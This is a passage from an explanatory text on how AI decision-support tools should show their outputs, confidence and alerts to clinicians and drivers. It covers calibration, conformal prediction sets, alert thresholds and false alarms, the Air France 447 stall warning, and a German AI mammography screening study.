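Until a team has such a comparison for its own product, a sensible default for rare, serious findings is to have clinicians record a first reading before the software shows its output. The software should keep that reading when the clinician changes it, so that the hospital can count changes for the better and for the worse. It should also record how long the first reading took. If that time falls to a few seconds, clinicians are probably clicking through to reach the boxes without doing a real first reading.

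Another option is to run the tool after the clinician finishes the report and show only disagreements. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites earlier studies in which radiologists disagreed on 1% to 3% of chest X-rays in a mix similar to daily practice. That suggests roughly 10 to 30 reports per 1,000 might deserve another look. But a tool that wrongly flags 11% of healthy patients, a typical figure according to Bernstein and colleagues, would flag about 110 reports per 1,000 healthy patients. Radiologists would reopen several correct reports for each one worth discussing, and might soon start dismissing the flags without reading them.

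### What a blank means

An image can lack a mark because the tool found nothing, has not finished, failed, or does not accept this type of image, or because someone switched the marks off. Some readers in the British mammography studies took a missing prompt as reassurance. The tool had processed those images, and a missing mark gives less reason for reassurance when it has not.

Designers sometimes leave the space blank when the tool finds nothing. This is reasonable when most images are normal, because people would soon stop noticing a message on every one. But it works only if every other state looks different. A hospital can check this by disconnecting the tool in a training session and timing how long staff take to notice. If nobody notices, a blank space could mean either that the tool found nothing or that it isn't running.

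Printing "Normal" on every unmarked image removes that ambiguity but may reassure readers too much. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, which used that word, radiologists missed far more of the wrongly labelled cancers than they had without AI. "Normal" also doesn't specify which condition the tool checked for. "Nodule check complete: none marked" is narrower and more accurate. Readers may still find it too reassuring, so a team should test the wording on images where the tool has missed a nodule.

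An empty lane on a car's display may mean that the car has detected no obstacle, or that glare from low sun has stopped the camera from detecting anything. When the camera can't detect obstacles, the display should remove the picture of the road and show the reason, because a driver could take an empty lane as permission to look away.

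## Showing how confident the model is

Low sun usually degrades a camera's picture over several seconds, and for part of that time the car still detects most obstacles. A display that can only show or hide the road cannot represent this partial loss, so designers often add a measure of confidence, such as a percentage, a colour or a phrase. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the measure is and how operators interpret it.

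### What calibration means and how to measure it

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted thing is really there. Of all the X-rays that a nodule detector scores 0.7, for instance, 70% should show a nodule. Let Y = 1 mean that a nodule is present, and let B be the score. The detector is perfectly calibrated if, for every value b,

P(Y = 1 | B = b) = b

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that the raw outputs of modern neural networks lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities, but often don't match how often the model is right. Developers can correct the outputs after training by using a separate group of labelled cases, called a calibration set.

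No test set has enough cases to check every possible score, so assessors sort the scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with its share of positive cases. The figures below are invented.

| Score | X-rays | Average score | Share with a nodule | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.08 | 6% | 2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 26% | 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 120 | 0.50 | 45% | 5 |
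| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 58% | 12 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 80 | 0.92 | 75% | 17 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the cases. Here it is about 5 percentage points, although the gap is 17 points in the top bin, where a radiologist is most likely to act on the score. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, even with only 80 X-rays, since the 95% range for the observed 75% runs from roughly 65% to 84%. The summary also doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and it can understate the true error, according to Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. An assessor should therefore ask for the whole table.

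A calibrated score can still be useless. If a quarter of patients have a nodule and the model gives every patient a score of 0.25, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish patients who have a nodule from those who don't. Assessors therefore also measure discrimination, often with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

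### Where a calibrated score can fail

Calibration is an average over some population, and errors in different parts of that population can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 X-rays score 0.7 for a nodule. Fixed machines took 800 of them, of which 75% show a nodule, and portable machines took the other 200, of which 50% do. That makes 700 nodules, so the score is calibrated for the hospital as a whole. But in a ward that uses only portable machines, an X-ray that scores 0.7 has a 50% chance of showing a nodule. If the hospital replaces its fixed machines with a new model of scanner, it won't know how often X-rays that score 0.7 show a nodule until it measures this again.

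The score can also overstate the probability of disease when the disease becomes rarer, even if the scanner stays the same. Suppose the developer calibrated the detector on a test set in which 25% of patients had a nodule, and a screening programme then uses it in a population where 1% do. The odds of a nodule before anyone looks at the image fall from 1 in 3 to 1 in 99, a factor of 33. A score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 in the test set, but a probability of only about 7% in the programme, assuming that nodules and healthy lungs look the same in both places. This mistake is easy to make because test sets often contain a higher proportion of patients with the disease.

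Pedestrian detectors in cars have a similar problem on new kinds of road. Perhaps 90% of the detections that a detector scores 0.9 are correct on the city streets where the developer calibrated it. On a country road lined with posts as tall as a person, more of the detections scored 0.9 may be posts mistaken for pedestrians. The software would still show 0.9, because it calculates the score from the image and has no record of its accuracy on that road.

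A stricter standard called multicalibration, which comes from research on fairness, requires the score to be calibrated in each of many groups at once. Developers could list each scanner type, age band and weather condition as a group. But each group needs enough labelled cases, and the standard does not cover groups that the developers did not list.

### Why a calibrated score can still mislead

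Operators seldom act on the score alone. A radiologist also looks at the image and has information about the patient that the model lacks. A sensible radiologist treats a higher score, or a stronger suspicion of their own, as stronger evidence of disease. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that in some situations nobody who reasons this way can make the best decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated score.

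The table gives a small example. Its four combinations are equally common, and each cell gives the share of cases that are truly positive.

| | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader not suspicious | 20% | 80% |
| Reader suspicious | 60% | 40% |

Both scores are calibrated, because 20% and 60% average 40%, and 80% and 40% average 60%. But when the reader is suspicious, only 40% of cases with the higher score are positive, compared with 60% of cases with the lower score. This could happen if old scars raise both the reader's suspicion and the model's score, while the model also detects faint tumours that readers overlook.

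The best possible rule picks the more likely outcome in each cell. The reader would call a case positive if the score is 0.6 or they are suspicious, but not both. This is right in 80%, 80%, 60% and 60% of cases in the four cells, or 70% overall. The rule is strange because a reader who sees a score of 0.6 would have to change their call from positive to negative on becoming suspicious.

If the reader treats both a higher score and more suspicion as stronger evidence, their best rule is to call every case positive unless the score is 0.4 and they are not suspicious. That rule is right 65% of the time, compared with 60% for following the score alone. It does no better because it is right in only 40% of the cases where the score is higher and the reader is suspicious. The reader makes 50 more errors per 1,000 cases than they would with the best rule that doesn't treat both signals this way,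 and checking the score's calibration would not reveal why.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further condition, which they call human alignment. If both the score and the user's own confidence are at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the first group must contain at least as large a share of positives. In symbols, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′)

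where H is the user's confidence before seeing the score. In the example, the largest violation is 40 percentage points, between the two cells with a score of 0.6. When the condition holds, a rule that treats higher values as stronger evidence can be the best possible one. When it fails slightly, the loss is limited in proportion to the violation.

Developers can meet the condition by calibrating the score separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, a score of 0.6 would become 0.8 for a reader who is not suspicious and 0.4 for one who is. A score of 0.4 would become 0.2 for the first reader and 0.6 for the second. A reader who then called everything above 0.5 positive would be right 70% of the time. The software has to know the reader's opinion before it shows a score, which is another reason to have clinicians record a first reading.

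### Evidence that alignment matters

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory against 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people, who dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, identified cities or guessed incomes with an AI's help. As the theory assumes, people became more confident as the AI's score rose, whatever they had thought before. Identifying cities, the task with the best alignment, was the only one in which they outperformed the AI alone. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so this result only suggests that better alignment helps.

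The same researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 703 participants (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*). In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black, and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. The largest violation of alignment was about 20 percentage points in the worst-aligned group and 6 in the best.

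Alignment helped most when participants first guessed the wrong colour, the less common one in the pile. These participants ended up with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. A fourth group saw the same biased cards as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated its scores using data from 302 other participants. Recalibration reduced the largest violation to 12 points but improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The 2-point gain is more relevant to a developer, who can change the score but not what a radiologist sees in the X-ray. Both results come from card players rather than clinicians, and each participant played only 24 rounds.

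With more practice, users might learn when to distrust a score. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that alignment makes this easier. For instance, a user with three levels of confidence who sees scores from 1 to 100 may have to learn what to do in 300 combinations. Under perfect alignment, they need to learn only three cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. But the proof assumes that users find out the truth after every case, and radiologists in screening often don't.

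### Percentages, colours and words

A percentage gives the most detail, but people disagree about what it means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight AI users mock-ups of a chatbot that displayed its confidence. Some read the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

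The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had no indicator, and others had a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or cautious or confident wording. Across the formats that expressed confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a very small difference given that the percentages were as far apart as 85% and 30%. Participants trusted the chatbot least when it showed a percentage, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. The study measured opinions of a single answer, so it can't show how people would act after months of use.

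Experts can also disregard a score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The study is small and gives no comparable figure for predictions shown without the score, so the score may have prevented some errors, but it did not prevent all of them.

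Colour bands are quicker to read than numbers but less precise. If the viewing software colours scores from 0.4 to 0.8 amber and higher ones red, a score of 0.79 looks the same as 0.41 and different from 0.81. In the binned table above, 51% of amber X-rays and 75% of red ones show a nodule, so a radiologist who takes red to mean "almost certain" would be wrong about one red X-ray in four. People also interpret colours by what they mean in other products, as happened with amber in the opening case.

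Words avoid the false precision of "71%", but they are vague. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier psychological studies to list the numbers that people attach to 115 phrases, such as 50% for "toss-up" and 99% for "definite". The list can help a designer choose a phrase, but its numbers are averages, and individual readers may understand the same phrase quite differently. If the set of phrases is small, it is safer to print the measured frequency beside each one, for example "likely (about 6 in 10)".

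### Sets of possible answers

Instead of giving one answer with a score, a model can list every answer it considers plausible. The usual method is conformal prediction, which lets the developer choose how often the list must include the right answer. For a target of 90%, it could work like this:

1. Take 99 labelled cases that the model has not trained on.
2. For each case, subtract the model's score for the correct answer from 1. A large result means the model fitted that case badly.
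3. Sort the results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, list every answer that scores above 0.15.

The model might list only "tumour" for a clear X-ray but "tumour, scar or infection" for an ambiguous one, so a longer list indicates more uncertainty. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are not calibrated, but only when new cases resemble the calibration cases, so it can fail with a new scanner.

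Cresswell and colleagues tested such lists in a randomized trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs that appeared for about a fifth of a second, judged the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. One group had no help, a second group always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third group saw conformal lists, which contained the right answer about as often as the three-answer lists did. Participants were more accurate with the conformal lists than with the three-answer lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with the conformal lists and 55.4% with the three-answer lists.

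People with the lists still did worse at recognizing emotions than the model alone, which was right about 67% of the time. The lists did not consistently save time, and they tended to make people less accurate on the kinds of object the model recognized poorly. The trial had no group that saw a single answer, but *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. On easy images, conformal lists were no better than a single answer and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the lists were short.

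The 95% guarantee is an average over all lists, but it is easy to misread as the probability that a particular list contains the right answer. Suppose 800 of 1,000 lists contain a single answer and are right 98% of the time, while the other 200, for difficult patients, are longer and right 83% of the time. Overall, 95% of the lists contain the right answer, but those for the difficult patients miss it about one time in six. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for such groups, although their own screens told participants that there was "a 92% probability" that the list included the answer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) similarly explains that a patient whose list contains diseases B and D has one of them with 95% probability.

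*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few cases, because it holds for a calibration set of any size. But the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. If many hospitals each used 19 cases and aimed for 95%, about one in ten would have lists that contain the right answer less than 89% of the time. With 999 cases each, about one in ten would have lists that contain it less than about 94% of the time.

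Even a correct guarantee may not match what the operator needs. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the relationship between such guarantees and decision-makers' goals murky. For example, the standard guarantee counts wrongly omitting "tumour" from a list the same as wrongly omitting "scar", but the consequences for the patient are very different.

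When a model predicts a quantity, it can give a range instead of a list of possible answers. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), nurses consistently rated calibrated ranges as clear and useful but disliked uncalibrated ones. These ratings are opinions, so they don't show whether the ranges improved the nurses' decisions.

### Declining to answer, and warning the driver

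A model can also abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is low. Suppose the detector in the binned table reports "nodule" for scores above 0.6 and "no nodule" for the rest. It is wrong on 198 of 1,000 X-rays. If it abstains on the 120 that score between 0.4 and 0.6, it is wrong on 144 of the remaining 880, so its error rate falls from 19.8% to 16.4%. But a radiologist still has to read those 120 X-rays, which are probably difficult. The detector would have been wrong on 54 of them, so abstaining reduces the total number of errors only if the radiologist is wrong on fewer than 54. Abstaining also doesn't prevent errors the model makes with high confidence.

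In a car, abstaining means asking the driver to take over, so it helps to show falling confidence beforehand. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*. They put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. Only one of the two groups saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. Those drivers took control faster, on average, when they needed to. They also trusted the car less and spent more time looking at things other than the road.

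Looking away from the road may be acceptable in a car designed to allow it, but it is a serious drawback with partial driving automation, where the driver must keep watching. Drivers who rely on the display to know when to look up have no protection when the car makes a mistake with high confidence. A car can often measure how snow makes driving harder, but its confidence may stay high when it misclassifies a lorry. A carmaker that tests such a display should therefore include a failure during which the display still shows high confidence, and measure how quickly drivers respond with and without the display.

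### What readers infer from a language model's wording

A tool that drafts a report or answers a doctor's question may show no confidence score. The reader then has to judge the model's confidence from the text, without seeing its internal confidence (the probability it assigns to its answer). Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of this information fails to reach readers. In their main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

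Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence ranked the right one higher about three times in four (AUC 0.75 to 0.78), compared with about six times in ten for readers (AUC about 0.59 to 0.60).

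Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Readers were also much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". In cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, however, they did not choose the right answer more often. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer even when they had reason to doubt the model's. Experts might make better use of the warning, but the study did not test them. The models are also old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

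Matching words to confidence is hard because models and people use the same words differently. Duan and colleagues found that language models often write "possible" when they are considerably more certain than a person would be. When the researchers converted GPT-4o's phrases into the numbers people attach to them, those numbers predicted correctness fairly well on science questions but worse than chance on a set of school mathematics problems. They developed a method that learns from a model's record what each phrase means when that model uses it. Software can then interpret the phrase correctly, but a doctor who reads "possible" will still understand it in the ordinary way unless the tool replaces it with a phrase that people understand as intended.

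Showing uncertainty in more detail can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people saw uncertainty marked for individual words or word fragments, for relations between parts of the answer, or for the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Marking relations led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. A team that adds such markings to a drafting tool should track how often users open the original image or record, since checking it less often could cancel out the benefit.

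### Checks for a reviewer

1. **What does the number refer to?** A score of 0.3 might be the chance that one marked spot is a nodule, that the X-ray contains any nodule, or that the patient has cancer. The difference can be large. If an X-ray has three marked spots, each with an independent 30% chance of being a nodule, the chance that at least one is a nodule is about 66%. Some scores aren't probabilities at all, and the display should not show those as percentages.
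2. **On which population did the developer calibrate it?** Ask for the binned table, the share of positive cases, the dates, and the scanners or roads involved. Then ask for the same table for the intended site and for each important group. If a group has too few cases to fill a table, the safety argument should not claim that the score is calibrated for it.
3. **Did rounding or banding change it?** Repeat the measurement using the values that users actually see. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did this in their card game, and confirmed that the rounded percentages still had a low calibration error. For colours and phrases, calculate the share of positive cases in each band. Repeat this after any change to the model, the band limits or the mix of patients.
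4. **Can users restate its meaning?** Show them the display and ask, "Of 100 cases that look like this, how many would be positive?" Compare their answers with the measured share, and look at the spread as well as the average, because answers of 20 and 80 average out to 50. Include cases in which the score conflicts with the user's own judgement, since a calibrated score can mislead there even if everyone understands it.

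## Setting alert thresholds and timing

Even with a well-calibrated score, someone has to choose the threshold at which the software alerts the operator. A lower threshold catches more of the events that matter but also causes more false alerts. The best choice depends on how rare those events are and how operators respond to alerts after many false ones.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

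Suppose 60 of 10,000 screening examinations show cancer, and a hospital can run its model at either of two thresholds. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that raise an alert, and specificity is the share of healthy examinations that don't. The figures are invented, and the dismissal rates are assumptions.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
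| Correct alerts | 54 | 48 |
| False alerts | 994 | 199 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 5% | 19% |
| Correct alerts that users dismiss (assumed) | 20% | 5% |
| Cancers acted on after an alert | 43 (72%) | 46 (76%) |

The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value. It is easiest to understand through odds:

odds of cancer after an alert = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

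When events are rare, precision depends almost entirely on specificity. Before any alert, the odds of an event are 60 to 9,940, or about 1 to 166. An alert multiplies those odds by 9 at the low threshold and by 40 at the high threshold. Raising the low threshold's sensitivity to 100% would only increase its multiplier to 10, and about 94% of its alerts would still be false.

Even a highly specific test may produce far more false alarms than true positives when the event it detects is rare. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculates what would happen if blood banks tested every donation for signs of an attack. With a specificity of 99.99%, they would get 1,390 false alarms a year. Assuming one attack a year, they could expect 3.7 true positives, or one for every 375 or so false alarms. If attacks were rarer, there would be fewer true positives but just as many false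 alarms.

In the screening example, the high threshold leads to action on more cancers although it detects fewer. This result depends on the assumed dismissal rates. If users dismissed 20% of correct alerts in both designs, the high threshold would lead to action on only 64% of cancers. It is better than the low threshold only if its users dismiss fewer than 10% of correct alerts. The comparison also omits cancers that readers find without an alert, and the high threshold leaves more cancers without one (12 instead of 6).

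### What false alarms do to the response

Designers often set alert thresholds low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. Most of the resulting alarms are false, and operators who trust the alarms less respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry wolf effect.

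Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, tested warnings with and without false alarms. In the first experiment, young drivers watched short dashcam clips and pressed a key to show whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Every clip contained a hazard. In some clips, three beeps sounded shortly before the hazard began, as it began or just after. Other clips had no beeps. Drivers responded faster with the beeps, whatever their timing, even though the beeps were missing from a fifth of the clips in that part of the experiment.

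In the second experiment, half the clips contained no hazard, and some of those had beeps too. The beeps were right 80% of the time for one group of drivers and 50% of the time for another. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than they did without warnings.

The warnings did not help even though their precision was 80%, compared with 19% for the better screening design. But the drivers were watching a screen for hazards and found about 93% of them, which left little room for improvement. Hazards were also less common than in the first experiment, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference. Song and Wolfe note that some simulator studies found faster braking even when more than 20% of warnings were false. The studies with eight or fewer false alarms per session found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates, whereas drivers in this experiment heard at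 least 20 false alarms. Studies of police-reported crashes also found that forward collision warnings reduced crash rates.

The evidence supports the direction of the assumption in the table, but not the figures of 20% and 5%. The precision users will tolerate probably also depends on the time and risk of responding to each alert. A radiologist can check a marked spot in a minute, while a driver who brakes hard for a false alert may be hit from behind.

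### How early to warn

In Song and Wolfe's first experiment, drivers located the hazard an average of 77 milliseconds after it began when the beeps came half a second early, and 289 milliseconds after it began when the beeps and the hazard started together. The earliest beeps lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points compared with no warnings.

Warning earlier causes more false alarms, because the danger may disappear before it reaches the car. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* describes this trade-off for warnings about emergency vehicles. Suppose, in a similar case, that 50 pedestrians walk towards the kerb and one steps into the road. Three seconds beforehand, all 50 look equally likely to step out, so if the car warned about each of them, only 2% of its warnings would be correct. One second beforehand, only three still look as if they might step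 out, so a third of the warnings would be correct. But a driver who needs a second and a half to react could not brake in time.

Solving this problem takes more than one threshold. A carmaker could mark all 50 people silently on the display, sound an alarm only for the last three, and let the car brake by itself when the driver no longer has time to. Each stage needs its own error rates, because a false mark on a screen does much less harm than false braking.

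### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

Air France flight 447 shows how a rule meant to prevent false alarms can make a warning misleading. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330, which had conventional automation, crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French investigators.

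As mentioned earlier, ice probably blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls lost their stall protection. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The captain was resting, and the copilot at the controls raised the nose, so the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, with a synthetic voice repeating "stall". Neither copilot mentioned it, and the one flying kept pulling the nose up.

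The warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air need enough airflow to work, so when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, the software treated the angle as invalid and switched the warning off, partly to prevent spurious warnings. In this stall, the angle was so steep that the measured speeds fell below that limit.

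About half a minute later, the copilot correctly lowered the nose. The measured speeds became valid again, and the stall warning returned. At least twice, he apparently reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. Anyone judging by the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall.

This reversal probably did not decide the outcome. The BEA considered it "doubtless already too late" to recover control by the time the captain returned, which was about when the warning first stopped. The crew's best chance came earlier, while the warning was sounding correctly. The BEA gives several possible reasons why they did not act on it:

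- Two very short stall warnings just after the autopilot disconnected may have seemed spurious. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to doubt such warnings.
- The pilots had rarely met a stall warning in training, and never at high altitude.
- No specific visual signal confirmed the sound, because the display had lost its speed limits.
- The copilot may have mistaken the shaking of the stall for a sign of flying too fast.
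- The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, reappeared and at times told him to raise the nose.

The accident also had causes outside the warning system. The copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. They did not start that procedure, and they coordinated poorly after losing the autopilot surprised them. Crews in earlier incidents had also repeatedly failed to use the procedure, but no one had noticed this pattern from the incident reports.

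In May 2026 a French appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 Atlantic crash, overturning a 2023 acquittal. According to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), the court highlighted a wider chain of causes than the investigators, who had focused mainly on the pilots. Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up on earlier sensor faults. Both companies said they would appeal.

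### Priority and grouping

In the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, a different alarm, a musical chord, sounded for 34 seconds. The crew could have silenced it with an unlit button, but one of them pressed the lit button beside it, perhaps to stop the noise. The BEA could not rule out that the chord prevented the crew from recognising the stall warning. Silencing the chord as soon as the stall warning began could have been one way to give the warning higher priority.

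The cockpit's message screen added to the confusion. Several computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but each reported only the effect on its own functions, such as the loss of automatic thrust, so no message named the cause. The software that ranked the messages also replaced them quickly as new ones arrived. One copilot read the messages out in a disorganised way. The BEA asked the European regulator to study a dedicated warning for such cases.

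Grouping would have put the shared cause first, for example "AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE", with its consequences listed underneath. The crew could then have gone straight to the right procedure. But the software may assign a separate fault to the wrong group and hide it. A design team should test one fault with many effects, and also test two unrelated faults at once to check that operators notice both.

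### What silence means

An alert can stop because the danger has passed, because the operator has silenced it, or because the system can no longer measure the danger. On flight 447, the third case sounded the same as the first. If the system loses the measurement during an alert, it should not end the alert without a message such as "STALL WARNING UNAVAILABLE".

Alternatively, the software could keep the alert on until valid data show that the danger has passed. This also has a drawback, because a failed sensor can keep a false alarm going indefinitely, much like the one that shook the control column throughout the first Lion Air crew's flight. The BEA recommended a review of how the stall warning should work at very low measured speeds, but did not prescribe a solution.

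A team can look for this kind of trap by listing every rule that suppresses an alert and simulating the danger on both sides of each rule's limit. The test should include the operator's correct response and the most likely wrong one. If the correct response starts an alarm or the wrong one stops it, the rule needs to change. A test that only checks that the alarm sounds when the danger first appears would have missed the fault on the A330.

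### A second look after a normal reading

Suppression works differently in a recent example from mammography. In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each examination independently, and any that either finds suspicious goes to a conference for discussion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists could use their ordinary software or a viewer with an AI system called Vara MG.

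The viewer used two thresholds. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, 59% of those in the AI group, as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it offered a "safety net". Radiologists first read these examinations without an alert. If they judged one unsuspicious, the viewer showed an alert that marked the suspicious area and asked them to accept or reject the suggestion. The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the viewer.

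| Stage of the safety net | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert shown after a normal reading | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Patient recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists saw an alert in fewer than 1% of examinations, accepted about half of the alerts, and found one cancer for every 11 alerts. In most of the other 1,726 cases, they had presumably already judged the examination suspicious, so an alert would have given them little new information.

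This design makes alerts less precise than a test of the model alone would suggest. In the earlier example, suppose readers have already found 48 of the 60 cancers and wrongly suspected 440 healthy patients. That leaves 12 cancers among the other 9,512 examinations. Even if the model detects these cancers as well as any others, the high threshold produces about 10 correct alerts and 190 false ones, a precision of 5% instead of 19%. But every correct alert now concerns a cancer the reader was about to miss. A team should calculate precision for the alerts that users will see.

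After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues reported 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

The adjustment matters because the groups were not randomized. Radiologists chose the software for each examination and could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software, which put more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for this, and the result held up in several checks, but unmeasured differences could remain. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the system.

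Eisemann and colleagues state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some of them. The researchers have not yet followed up the 1,156 rejected alerts, so nobody knows how many were correct. Much of the overall increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that does not always become invasive, so some patients may have had treatment they did not need.

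PRAIM also can't show that an alert after the reading works better than one before it, because no group saw the same alerts earlier. The "normal" tag appeared before the reading. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a safety-net alert. They still found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations in the AI group. A clearer count of the cancers they missed there will require longer follow-up.

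### Fewer alerts, or fewer hidden events

Sending fewer alerts can help because operators have limited time, and false alarms can make them slower to respond to correct ones. The screening example shows that a less sensitive design can even lead to action on more cancers. But a higher threshold also means that some real events will trigger no alert, and these events may not be spread evenly.

*Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* describes a simulation of alarms from a system that predicted which of nine symptoms would get worse after cancer treatment. When the system raised alarms for the riskiest 10% of cases for each symptom, more than a third of treatments had at least one alarm. The researchers then cut that share to 10% by applying a single risk threshold to every symptom. Precision rose for seven of the nine symptoms, but the system produced no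 alarms for nausea or anxiety, the two that worsened least often. Before this change, 28.5% of the nausea alarms had been correct, and they had caught about a third of the cases in which nausea got worse. An average precision figure would have made the change look like an improvement.

The reason for suppressing an alert matters more than the number suppressed. The safety net holds back an alert when the operator has already recorded the same finding, which is fairly safe. Holding one back because the measurement has become unreliable is dangerous unless the operator is told. Delaying one for fear of false alarms, as Uber did in Tempe, leaves less time to act. For rare but serious events, a separate threshold or a quieter list for later review is usually better than no alert.

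A hospital can check for cancers missed because of its alert threshold by having radiologists review some of the suppressed cases, but a small sample won't reveal much. In the screening example, moving from the low threshold to the high one removes 795 false alerts and 6 correct ones. A random sample of 100 of these 801 cases would contain fewer than one cancer on average, so finding none would be weak evidence that the higher threshold is safe.

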